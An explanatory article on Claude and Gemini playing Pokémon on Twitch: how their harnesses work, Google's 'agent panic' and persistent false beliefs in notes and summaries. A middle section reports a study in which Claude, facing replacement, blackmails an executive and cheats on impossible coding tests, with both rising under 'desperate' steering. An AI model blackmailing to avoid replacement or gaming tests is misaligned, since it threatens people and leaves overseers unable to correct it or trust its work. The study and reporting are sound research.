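# Panic and confusion of language models playing Pokémon on livestreams

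## The livestreams and how the models play

Claude Plays Pokémon and Gemini Plays Pokémon are livestreams on Twitch that began in early 2025. In each, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, plays a Pokémon game from the 1990s. The model receives the state of the game, writes out some reasoning, chooses which buttons to press and receives the result, repeating this cycle for hundreds of hours. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. Viewers can read the reasoning before each move, so when the model goes wrong, they can often see the assumptions in its reasoning.

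The runs in 2025 often went wrong. Models wandered around single caves for days, and Gemini's reasoning seemed to get worse when its Pokémon were weak. Models later finished several of the games. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that Gemini models finished Pokémon Blue, Yellow Legacy and Crystal during 2025. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 finished Red (TechRadar, *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*), as did Claude (forum post, *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*). Claude Fable 5 also completed FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. The blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* describes an attempt to reproduce that run.

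### The game

Pokémon Red and Blue came out in Japan in 1996 and elsewhere in 1998, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*. The two games are nearly the same, though a few species of Pokémon appear in only one of them. The rules below apply to both.

The player steers a boy across a grid of square tiles. There are eight buttons: four directions, A, B, Start and Select. Some tiles are floor, some are wall or water, and some are doors, stairs or ladders that lead to a different map. If the character walks into a wall, he stays where he is, and a player who isn't watching closely can miss this. The screen shows an area of only ten tiles by nine. This hardly matters in a town, but in a cave the player sees only a little rock and floor and has to remember how the passages connect.

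To talk to someone, the player stands in front of them, faces them and presses A. Some parts of the story advance only after the player talks to the right character or gives them the right item. The player must find and talk to a character called Bill before the game goes any further, and a thirsty guard blocks a road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine.

Pokémon are the creatures that do the fighting, and the player carries up to six. Wild Pokémon appear at random in tall grass and caves, and other trainers challenge the player on sight. The two sides take turns using moves. Each Pokémon knows up to four moves, and each move has a small number of power points, one of which is spent every time it is used. Hits reduce a Pokémon's health points, and it faints when it has none left. Pokémon Centers in towns restore health and power points for free. There is no Pokémon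 Center halfway through a long cave, so low health and power points are a problem there, and this is one of the situations in which Google saw what it named "agent panic".

A player can leave a cave by walking out, using an item called an Escape Rope, using the move DIG, or losing. When the last Pokémon faints, the player "blacks out" and wakes at a Pokémon Center with half their money gone. They keep their team, items and story progress, so a blackout is a smaller setback than it sounds. Both Claude and Gemini have at times made their whole team faint on purpose to get out of a cave.

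Pokémon gain levels by winning battles, and each has a type, such as Fire, Water or Electric, that is strong against some types and weak against others. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run in which Gemini chose the Fire-type Charmander as its first Pokémon and lost to Misty, who fights with Water types. Gemini then spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water, by around 25 levels in total, and won the rematch.

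Misty is one of eight Gym Leaders, the bosses of the game, each of whom gives the player a badge. After earning the eighth badge, the player goes through a last cave, Victory Road, and battles the four trainers of the Elite Four, and then the Champion. Beating them puts the player in the Hall of Fame, which is what people mean by finishing the game.

The route between badges has many obstacles that the player can only get past with certain moves. CUT takes down small trees, FLASH lights up dark caves, SURF crosses water and STRENGTH pushes boulders. FLY carries the player back to any town already visited. To use one of these moves, the player must obtain the item that teaches it, find a Pokémon able to learn it, put that Pokémon in the team and teach it the move. Each step can require several more. For FLASH, Gemini had to catch ten species of Pokémon, walk back to find an assistant who hands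 over the item, catch a Pikachu in Viridian Forest, swap it into the team at a computer and then teach it the move. This isn't hard for a person, but it requires keeping a goal in mind through many small distractions.

Accounts of the streams often mention a few places in the game. Mt. Moon is an early cave with several floors connected by ladders. The Rocket Hideout has floor tiles that send the player sliding in a fixed direction. The Safari Zone charges 500 yen for entry and makes the player leave after 500 steps. The player must find two necessary items there, and one who fails too often could run out of money and be stuck in a softlock, where the game still runs but progress is impossible. Gemini needed 17 attempts there in its first run and 5 in its second. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches, as in the puzzle game Sokoban.

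### How the two streams began

David Hershey works at Anthropic, where he helps client companies build agents. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he says he wanted a way to watch how Claude handles very long tasks. He started the project around June 2024, inspired partly by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 event in which 1.16 million people tried to play Red together by typing button presses into a chat. At first it was big news if Claude left the house where the game begins and found Professor Oak, who gives the player a first Pokémon. Hershey posted updates to a company chat channel that most of his colleagues ignored, and tried again with each major new model.

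He thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to show promise. Anthropic made the project part of that model's launch on 24 February 2025, and the public stream opened the same month. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) includes a chart comparing the company's models on Pokémon Red. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house, while 3.7 Sonnet beat three Gym Leaders in roughly 35,000 actions. Anthropic had not trained 3.7 Sonnet to play Pokémon, but the model had learned some facts about the game from its general training, such as the Gym Leaders' names and the order in which to fight them.

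Gemini Plays Pokémon followed on 28 March 2025. Its developer, Joel Zhang, is a software engineer not affiliated with Google. On the project's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang writes that Claude's setup had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. He picked Blue because Claude was already playing Red, and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he played.

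### One action on the Gemini stream

A language model produces text and can't see a Game Boy or press its buttons by itself. It plays through software called a harness, or "scaffolding", which gives it game information, tools and some kind of memory, and turns its choices into button presses. The model's context is the text and images it can read when it makes a choice. It bases each choice only on this context and what it learned in training.

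Zhang's harness connects to an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy on an ordinary computer. Before each action, the software takes a screenshot and lays a grid over it. It also reads the player's position, the state of the team and details of the map directly from the game's memory, because Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to get the information it needed from the image. Gemini receives all this and either answers with button presses or hands the problem to a specialised helper. The software finds the buttons in the answer, presses them, waits for the game to catch up and takes the next screenshot.

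Besides the current screen, the context includes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions. According to Google, Gemini's prompt tells it to beat Pokémon Blue, explains how to read the text version of the screen and gives a few general tips. Gemini also keeps a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with plans for exploration, preparation, team composition and things going wrong. It can change these goals and plans at any time.

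The harness also keeps a map, which starts out blank and fills in as Gemini explores. For every tile Gemini has seen, the harness stores the coordinates, the kind of tile and the number of visits, and it marks the doors and ladders that lead elsewhere. Gemini reads this as text. Some viewers called the map cheating. Zhang replied that people build maps in their heads while they play and that language models couldn't yet do so on their own. That seems fair, but because Gemini had the map, we can learn little from its runs about whether it could have kept track of a cave by itself.

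The record of recent actions stays in the context for about 100 turns, and then a summary replaces it. Every 1,000 turns, the harness has the summaries compressed again, so a discovery from early in the game reaches the model weeks later as a summary of a summary. In these runs, Gemini had no note files that it could write and later reread. Zhang's June 2025 list of future plans still included notes, with a question mark, and the later Yellow Legacy run introduced a notepad.

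Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, acts as a critic. It reads the same context as the player and tries to point out hallucinations (confident but false statements) and other mistakes. It also suggests what to do next in a "Walkthrough", which comes from its training rather than a guidebook. Zhang warns that this advice is often wrong or incomplete. The player and critic are the same model with different instructions, so there is no particular reason to expect the critic to know the plot of Pokémon Blue better.

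Gemini can also call on two helpers, which are again instances of Gemini with special prompts. The pathfinder works out a route across the explored map by reasoning alone, instead of running a standard search algorithm as code. It simulates a search in its own text, for instance by listing all the tiles one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target, and it checks the answer against the map. It often needed more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and found routes of up to 50 actions, with a few as long as 150.

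The other helper handles boulder puzzles. Zhang added it when Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road unaided and was making slow progress on the other two. Its prompt describes how boulders move and what a valid solution looks like. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of both helpers' prompts.

### One action on the Claude stream

Hershey's harness gives the model less help. Anthropic's launch post lists basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Hershey also added an overlay that helps Claude interpret the screen, and a way to read the game's memory so that misreading the screen would cause fewer problems. Anthropic's coding agent programmed much of the overlay.

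Claude writes a paragraph of reasoning before each action. In a typical example from Engadget, it has met a wild Zubat on its way to a certain spot and concludes that it should run away to save its strength. Claude then calls one of its tools. The early version of the stream had three: one to press buttons, one to walk the character to a chosen spot on the current screen, and one to edit Claude's notes. After each call, Claude got a new screenshot and fresh data from the game's memory. It sees nothing between screenshots, so if it presses "up" four times and hits a tree on the second press, it sees only where the character ended up.

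The notes, which the project calls a knowledge base, are Claude's long-term memory. They record where it is, what it has done and what it plans to do. The conversation grows with every action and would soon be too long for the model to read. When it reaches a set length, Claude writes a summary, the harness deletes the old conversation, and Claude continues with only the summary and the notes. After each summary, a second instance of Claude, known to viewers as Critic Claude, checked the notes for contradictions and gaps. It also tried to stop the player from getting stuck. Hershey later removed both Critic Claude and the hints that helped Claude make sense of the picture.

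So nearly all the information Claude has about the earlier part of its run comes from text it wrote. The harness can read the current position and the contents of the bag from the game's memory, but it can't report that a tunnel was a dead end or that a character has nothing more to say. If Claude gets one of these facts wrong in its notes, the error remains after the conversation that produced it is gone.

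The design is deliberately simple. Hershey told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it does. A viewer's forum post, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, describes the Claude stream as the best test of progress in the underlying models because similar projects give their models significantly more help.

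People who followed both streams disagreed about whether Gemini got more help than Claude with navigation. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, a post from the time of Gemini's first run, suggests that Claude arguably had the better tool, because an ordinary program reliably did the walking. A commenter replied that this program could only reach places already on the screen, whereas Gemini's pathfinder could plan a trip halfway across the map if Gemini had already explored the route. I think the commenter has the better case for mazes, because the ones that trapped the models are larger than one screen, so Claude still had to work out which way to go.

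The on-screen reasoning is good evidence of what a model wrote before it pressed a button, but weaker evidence of why it pressed it. Anthropic warned in its launch post that nobody knows for certain whether a model's written thoughts reflect what drives its choices, and that models often act on factors they never mention.

### The two Gemini 2.5 Pro runs

Gemini's first run ended on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours. Zhang kept building the harness live on stream throughout the run, changing it as difficulties arose. For example, Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April, and Gemini used it to get through a maze in the Rocket Hideout that it had been unable to solve. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* mentions other interventions, such as limits on the use of escape items.

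Zhang says he gave Gemini only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key, a step the original game requires because of a bug. But according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, he also told Gemini directly to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze there. Gemini left the floor anyway.

The second run began on 22 May, to coincide with the relaunch of the Claude stream with Claude 4. This time Zhang kept the harness fixed and promised not to step in unless a limitation of the system left Gemini truly stuck. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run, even though it went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult, optional cave it had skipped before.

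The second run had the finished harness, but it also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a prompt that instructed the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it remembered about the game. With one run under each set of conditions, it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

### Why hours and action counts don't compare

Comparisons between projects are even less reliable. In spring 2025 Gemini had come nearly twice as far as Claude, with about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. However, Google counts one action each time the model sends a sequence of button presses, however long, and notes that other projects may count differently. An agent that sends ten presses at a time will show fewer actions than one that sends them singly, even if both walk the same route. Karten and colleagues count individual presses in their own experiments,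 so "A, A, down" is three whether or not the model sends it in one go. The stream counters don't work that way, so the 6,470 steps that TechRadar gives for GPT-5 can't be compared directly with Gemini's or Claude's totals.

Measuring progress in hours doesn't require a definition of an action, but the result depends on how fast the model answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than 2.5 Pro, acted much faster in the same harness but needed more actions to reach the same places.

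The harness matters under either measure. In an experiment written up in *Research Notes*, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tried on a basic version of Hershey's code. Without refinements, all of them had trouble getting out of the bedroom where the game starts. Luck also plays a part. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't pick up an item it needed, and the time Claude took to leave Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* estimates that a proper benchmark would need at least ten full playthroughs per model, which at the speed of early 2025 would have taken about a year.

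## Gemini's "panic" when its Pokémon were weak

Google describes "agent panic" in four sentences near the end of its Gemini 2.5 report. It says Gemini 2.5 Pro got into various situations that caused it to "simulate" panic, and gives one example, a team low on health or power points. Gemini would then repeatedly write in its thoughts that it needed to heal the team immediately or get out of the dungeon, for instance with the move DIG or an Escape Rope. Gemini also seemed to reason worse at these times, and for stretches of play it completely stopped using the pathfinder, which helped it plan routes. This behavior occurred often enough that viewers in the Twitch chat noticed when it was happening.

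A person deep in a cave with a weak team would also think about healing, and might well decide to leave. Trying to leave without the pathfinder is stranger, since a player walking out of a maze especially needs a route. Gemini could have asked for one, and nothing in Zhang's description on the *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page links the tool to the team's condition.

The danger was also smaller than Gemini's thoughts suggested, since a blackout is a fairly small setback. Escaping also sets the player back, because DIG and the Escape Rope in Red and Blue return the player to the last Pokémon Center. A player who escapes near the far end of a cave has to redo most of it.

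### Google's careful wording

Google's word "simulate" leaves open whether anything inside Gemini resembled fear. Google writes that the panic "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning, so the two seemed to occur together, but it doesn't claim that one caused the other. It calls the decline "qualitatively observable", meaning that somebody watching could see it, but gives no measurement. It doesn't say how many episodes there were, how long they lasted, or how often Gemini used the pathfinder when its team was healthy. It also doesn't say how often Gemini carried on as normal when its team was weak. Those stretches would count against the pattern, but they are easy to forget because little happens in them.

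The viewers were probably right that Gemini kept repeating itself, but their reactions are not good evidence that it also used the pathfinder less. Anyone reading the stream could see Gemini write repeatedly that it must heal. It is harder to notice that a model hasn't called a tool for a while, and viewers can't judge whether that is unusual unless they know how often the model normally calls it. Finding out whether Gemini used the pathfinder less than it would have with a healthy team in the same place would require the logs.

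### How the press retold it

PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* says Gemini's first run took 813 hours because of panic and a long search for an item that doesn't exist in the game. Google doesn't make this link, nor does it report how many hours Gemini lost while panicking, which would be needed to support it. Neglect of the pathfinder can't explain the slow early part of the run either, because Zhang added the tool only about halfway through. PC Gamer also writes as if Gemini tried to flee whenever its team was in trouble, but Google reports only that this happened on a number of separate occasions.

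NDTV's *Google's AI Chatbot Panics When Playing Video Game Meant For Children* says panic is "causing" the decline in reasoning, while Google wrote that panic "appears to correlate" with it. NDTV quotes Google's other three sentences almost in full but leaves that one out. It also shortens Google's "qualitatively observable degradation" to "qualitative degradation", which sounds like a change in the kind of reasoning rather than a change that people noticed by eye.

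Both articles say that AI models don't experience emotions, and PC Gamer objects to the name "agent panic" as an attempt to make the model seem human. People also use "panic" for different things, which is a more practical problem with the name. AWS Community's *Five LLMs battled Pokemon* describes "panic switching", in which a model facing a strong opponent keeps swapping Pokémon, giving the other side free turns to attack. Some models did this even though the prompt explicitly warned them not to.

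*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competition and benchmark for Pokémon-playing programs, uses "panic behavior" to mean something different. In its account, weaker models followed a small mistake in battle with more mistakes until they lost a battle they could still have won. The paper says Google had observed this too, but Google was describing a model that wrote constantly about healing and neglected a navigation tool. The two behaviors may have the same cause, but seeing one doesn't confirm the other.

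### Weak teams and hard places

Pathfinder calls could become rarer at low health even if low health had no effect on Gemini's reasoning. Teams often get weak deep inside caves, and Gemini had trouble with caves whatever state its team was in. A weak team may also be in the middle of a string of battles, or Gemini may be using DIG to leave the cave, and in neither case does it need a route planner.

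The made-up numbers in this table illustrate how large this effect could be. They represent a hypothetical count of pathfinder calls across 2,000 of Gemini's actions, sorted by the team's health and by whether Gemini was walking or fighting.

| Invented numbers | Walking actions | Calls while walking | Battle actions | Calls in battle | Calls per 100 actions | Calls per 100 walking actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
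| Normal health | 800 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Low health | 200 | 20 | 800 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

When Gemini is walking, it calls the pathfinder 10 times per 100 actions at both normal and low health. Its rate across all actions falls from 8 calls per 100 at normal health to 2 at low health because it spends less time walking. Walking makes up 80% of its actions at normal health (0.8 × 10 = 8) and 20% at low health (0.2 × 10 = 2).

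The same numbers can produce long gaps with no calls at all. Suppose each walking action independently has a 10% chance of including a call. A stretch of 100 actions at low health contains about 20 walking actions, so the chance of seeing no calls is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about one in eight. At normal health, the same stretch contains about 80 walking actions, and the chance drops to about one in 4,600. Viewers of such a stream would rarely see Gemini go that long without the pathfinder unless its team was weak, and they might reasonably conclude that weakness made it forget the tool.

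If low health made Gemini neglect the tool, the rate of calls per walking action would fall too, perhaps to 4 calls in the 200 walking actions at low health instead of 20. Under the same assumption, luck would typically change the expected 20 calls by only about 4, so it would be an unlikely explanation for a fall to 4 calls. Real calls probably come in clusters, so a careful researcher would compare many separate episodes instead of treating every action as independent. They would also compare actions within the same cave and analyze separately the times when Gemini escaped by DIG. A full log of the information that Zhang's harness collects should contain the data for this count.

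### Imitation and repetition

If the walking rate did turn out to fall within the same cave, the effect of low health would need an explanation. PC Gamer suggests that Gemini may simply be copying patterns from its training data. Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, in which characters who are hurt and trapped tend to think about little else and make hasty decisions. A prompt that shows a team with almost no health in a dark cave resembles the start of such a scene. A model that continued it plausibly would write urgent thoughts and might also make careless choices.

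Imitation easily explains the urgent thoughts, but the missing pathfinder calls are harder to explain. The pathfinder is a second copy of Gemini that the model can ask for directions, and Gemini's training data probably contains few examples of people forgetting to use something like it. The model would have to have learned a more general pattern, that people under stress overlook obvious options. That is possible, but it assumes more than the model picking up a style of writing.

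If imitation causes the panic, wording should matter a lot. The panic should weaken if a researcher describes the Pokémon as machines and their health as battery charge, without changing the game itself. Asking Gemini to think like a calm expert should also help, but an instruction may not help much, since the warning against panic switching failed in the AWS Community battles.

Repetition alone might also be enough to make Gemini neglect the pathfinder. Suppose Gemini writes on 60 turns in a row that it must heal, and all 60 statements stay in its context. The instructions may mention the pathfinder only once or twice. With so much of the context about healing, the model could keep writing about it and overlook the tool, without anything like fear. Repetition would have the same effect with a goal unrelated to danger.

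The harness made this possible in several ways. Gemini could also write healing into its goals and summaries, and the critic, which read the same text, might have repeated the need to heal instead of pointing out the problem. However, Google says only that the harness kept the sequence of actions and the summaries. If it discarded Gemini's thoughts between turns, far fewer repeated statements would have remained to crowd out other information.

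Google found that Gemini played worse once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) discusses this result as a lesson about how much context to give an agent. The result makes crowding out more believable, but a long context isn't necessarily repetitive, and even a fairly short one can consist mostly of sentences about healing.

The timing of the panic would help show whether Gemini is affected by repeated text or imitating a frightened person. If repetition is the cause, Gemini should use its tools normally when health first gets low, do worse as the statements pile up, and recover when a summary removes them, unless the summary repeats them. If imitation is the cause, Gemini could panic on the first turn that shows low health.

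### Emotion-like states inside a model

Low health might also change something inside the model that affects its choices, whether or not the change shows up in its writing. This would have been mostly speculation when Google published its report in June 2025. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) has since reported finding states of roughly this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changing the model's behaviour by manipulating them.

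The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories, across 100 topics, about a character who felt that way. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, known as activations. The researchers recorded these while the model processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a direction in the model's activations associated with that emotion rather than with stories in general.

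These vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. In one test, the researchers gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. Activity along the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. A model would need this kind of sensitivity for a drop from 50 health points to 5 to set off something like alarm. The vectors also shifted in a situation somewhat like running low on power points in a cave. When Claude wrote during a coding session that it had already used 501,000 tokens of its budget and needed to be efficient, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active.

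To test whether the vectors affect behaviour or only accompany it, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations as it worked, a method called steering. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as large as the typical activation at that point in the network. A negative strength pushes the model away from the emotion.

The researchers tried this in two situations. In the first, Claude plays an email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers measured how often it resorted to blackmail. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In the second, Claude has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. It can admit this or cheat. One of these tasks required adding up long lists of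 numbers impossibly fast, and Claude could cheat with a shortcut that worked only for the kind of list in the tests.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% when they did the same with the "calm" vector. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions didn't simply make the model behave badly.

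Steering is artificial, and strong steering could produce effects that never occur in normal use. The evidence from unsteered runs is weaker but consistent with the steering results. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. The versions that produced more blackmail also tended to produce more activity along the "desperate" vector, even before Claude began to answer, though the match wasn't perfect. In an unsteered coding session that ended in cheating, this activity rose as Claude's attempts failed and dropped when the cheat passed the tests.

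These findings make an internal state a serious candidate for the cause of Gemini's panic, but they don't show that it was the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues studied a different model and measured blackmail and cheating, which are different sorts of failure from neglecting a useful tool. A desperate model that tries anything to reach its goal might even call the pathfinder more. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that other factors contribute to the behaviours they studied, and that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

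Their work also raises doubt about whether viewers can judge panic from a model's text. When they steered Claude towards desperation on the list task, it cheated without any sign of emotion in its text. When they steered it away from calm, it wrote in capitals and interrupted itself. So the Twitch viewers could have missed episodes in which the same internal change affected Gemini's play without showing in its written thoughts.

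The forum post *When emotion descriptors fail* describes work by Wang and colleagues that maps the parts of a network involved in expressing emotion. This work could help explain why Gemini wrote so urgently about healing. It is less relevant to how Gemini used its pathfinder tool, because a model can write anxiously and still choose its tools well.

Imitation and an internal state can also both be part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, and that they may naturally develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. On that view, the model has the internal state because it imitates people, and the imitation affects its choices through that state.

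Repetition may also have prolonged Gemini's panic. The emotion vectors in Claude mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, rather than persisting for hours like a mood. The model can still look back at earlier parts of its context. If Gemini works similarly, something had to keep renewing its panic through a long stretch of play. The low numbers on every new screen could have done that, and so could its own earlier statements about healing.

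### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment could separate these causes better than any log, because an emulator can save a game and restart it from that point. A researcher would wait until Gemini was in a cave with a weak team and had begun to repeat that it must heal, then save both the game and the model's context. They would make several copies, change one thing in each, and run each copy perhaps 50 times. They would block DIG and Escape Ropes in every copy so that Gemini had to walk. They would mainly measure the number of pathfinder calls per 100 walking actions.

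One copy would stay unchanged for comparison. In another, the researcher would restore the team's health in the game's memory but leave the old statements about healing in the context. If Gemini was reacting to the health numbers on the screen, it should start calling the pathfinder again. If it was neglecting the pathfinder only because the cave was confusing, the change would make no difference. The change would also make little difference at first if the old statements were drawing Gemini's attention away from the tool.

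Deleting the statements while leaving the team weak would test repetition more directly. If Gemini recovered, that would suggest the statements had been causing the problem. The researcher should also delete an equal amount of unrelated text from another copy, because a shorter context might help by itself. A further copy could describe health as battery charge throughout and leave everything else unchanged. If the calls returned in that copy, the association with injured people would be a likely cause of the problem.

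None of these changes could rule out an internal state, because that state would also respond to the numbers and the wording. To test for one, researchers would have to find vectors for desperation and calm inside Gemini, check whether the model's activations along them differ between the healthy and weak copies, and then steer the model towards calm without altering its context. If it went back to using the pathfinder, that would be strong evidence that the state was affecting its choices. Only Google could do this with Gemini, because outsiders don't have access to its activations, but they could try the experiment on a model whose weights are public.

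### Later Gemini models

Later in 2025, Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal and wrote about it in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the Elite Four, the Champion and the hidden boss, Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only four badges. The last battle took seven hours, and Gemini 3 Pro won it with an elaborate plan it named "Operation Zombie Phoenix".

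A model that can plan its way through a seven-hour battle doesn't always play badly under pressure. But this was only one battle, which the model won, and Google's observation was mainly about how Gemini played while trying to get out of dungeons. Gemini 3 Pro may have finished much faster because it panicked less, or because it was better at everything else and let its team get weak less often.

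The results from Karten and colleagues also give some reason to expect improvement. They saw panic in battle among weaker models, and in their contest between language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an expected win rate of 56% against the rest of the field, while its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, had 82%. They don't report how often each model panicked, so better tactics alone could explain the higher win rate. Zhang's race would allow a better comparison, because both models played the same game in the same harness. Someone with the logs could count how often each model used its navigation tools while walking with a healthy team and with a weak one.

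## False beliefs that survive in notes and summaries

Gemini's panic came and went with the condition of its team, but its false beliefs about the game could last much longer because it had written them into text that it reread before every action. A "belief" here is only a statement that the model keeps writing and acting on. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for misinformation about the state of the game in the goals, the summary and other parts of the context. This misinformation can take a very long time to undo, and until then the model may pursue impossible or irrelevant goals.

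In Google's example, a guard blocks an entrance, and Gemini would walk into a house and out again in case the guard then moved. A person might try that once or twice, but a model can keep repeating it if the idea appears in several parts of its context.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Gemini's summary schedule makes it easy for the model to start treating a guess as fact. In an invented example, a guard refuses to let Gemini pass at action 40, and Gemini writes that he might want a key from the house next door. It then sets itself the primary goal "get the key", which leaves out the "might".

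At action 100, a summary replaces the record of the first 100 actions. The summary has to be short, so it includes "the guard wants a key" but leaves out what the guard said and why a key seemed likely. Once the conversation is gone, nothing in the context shows that the key was a guess. Gemini then reads the same claim in both the summary and its goals.

Gemini writes the next summary with the first one in its context, so it will probably mention the key again. By action 1,000, the key can appear in ten summaries. All ten mentions come from one remark at action 40, though they look like separate confirmations. The harness then compresses the summaries, and a statement that appears in all ten is likely to remain.

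The critic reads the same context every 25 turns, so in this example it runs 39 times between action 40 and action 1,000. It can still read what the guard said at actions 50 and 75, and also at 100 if it runs before the summary. The other 36 or 37 times, it can only compare the summaries with each other and with Gemini's goals. Google lists the critic among the causes of Gemini's fixations.

Suppose Gemini searches the house at action 1,010 and finds no key. It can change its goal immediately, but the compressed summary that mentions the key may stay in the context until the next compression at action 2,000, and Gemini could read it and set the same goal again. This would help explain why Google found that these errors took so long to undo.

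Like Claude's notes, Gemini's summaries are most likely to be wrong about facts that the harness can't read from the game's memory, such as what a character wants or what Gemini has to do next.

### The search for the TEA

The TEA is the item in PC Gamer's account that doesn't exist in Blue, the game Gemini was playing. It comes from the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, where the thirsty guard wants it instead of a drink from a vending machine. At several points, Gemini became convinced that it needed the TEA. Google says Gemini spent "many, many hours" looking for the item or trying to give it to the guard, but doesn't give a figure.

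Gemini's mistake came from applying a true fact about the remakes to Blue, not from misreading the screen. Little in Blue could have corrected it, because the guard is thirsty in both versions and the lack of TEA in the bag could just mean that Gemini hadn't found any yet. The critic had presumably learned the same fact about the remakes, so it was no more likely to notice the mistake.

Clearing the context wouldn't reliably fix the TEA error either, because the idea of the TEA came from training and Gemini could think of it again the next time it met the guard. Deleting the summaries and goals would get rid of Gemini's invented key if it exists only there.

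### Telling Gemini to play as a newcomer

The newcomer prompt in Gemini's second run was partly meant to prevent such errors. It covered Gemini's knowledge of events, item locations and where wild Pokémon appear. Google says the prompt seems to have worked at least partially, because the second run avoided several hallucinations from other games. It adds that the prompt may have kept Gemini from using ordinary knowledge of the game, which hurt it "in a few critical places". Google doesn't say which places, and too much else changed between the runs to measure either effect.

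Remembered facts can help a lot. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Gemini's first run got much further than an early Claude model simply because Gemini had memorised the way out of Cerulean City, which was past a tree on the east side that it could cut down. A player who followed the newcomer instruction would have to ignore that knowledge and search the city.

*The Brave Wanderer* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps. It compares Claude's progress in FireRed, which has many published walkthroughs, with its progress in a fan-made Pokémon game that it had never read a guide for. Both runs used the same model and harness and lasted 2,000 actions. In FireRed, Claude won the first badge and got as far as a person would in about 2.5 to 3 hours. In the fan-made game, it got only as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes and was still on the first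 mission of the prologue. There was only one run of each game, and the fan-made game may have a harder opening. Gemini still had its knowledge in the second run and could use some of it despite the instruction, so the newcomer prompt probably set it back by less than the gap between Claude's two runs.

A commenter on Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), citing Hershey, says that Claude's prompt contained similar advice not to trust its instincts about the game and to rely on the memories in its context. This is reasonable protection against mistakes like the TEA, but it makes a false note more dangerous, because the model's knowledge of the game is one of the few things that could contradict the note.

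Models may rely too heavily on their notes even without such advice. *Research Notes: Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* reports that none of the three models seemed able to give more weight to its own knowledge of the game than to whatever text was in its context. All three know that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town. But they often mistook his assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the story, even after talking to the assistant more than once.

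### Claude and the wall in Cerulean City

Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make a guess, then spend hours believing it and making bad decisions. He considered this an improvement because earlier models kept believing a guess more or less forever.

The first public run suggests that Claude 3.7 could do that too. It got through Mt. Moon and reached the next town, Cerulean City, where it searched the southern wall over and over for a way through. A viewer commenting on Bradshaw's post says that by the end, Claude's notes consisted almost entirely of false claims about its progress and how to get further. The person running the stream said "some runs just are cursed" and let viewers vote on whether to start again. The run ended after 35,000 actions.

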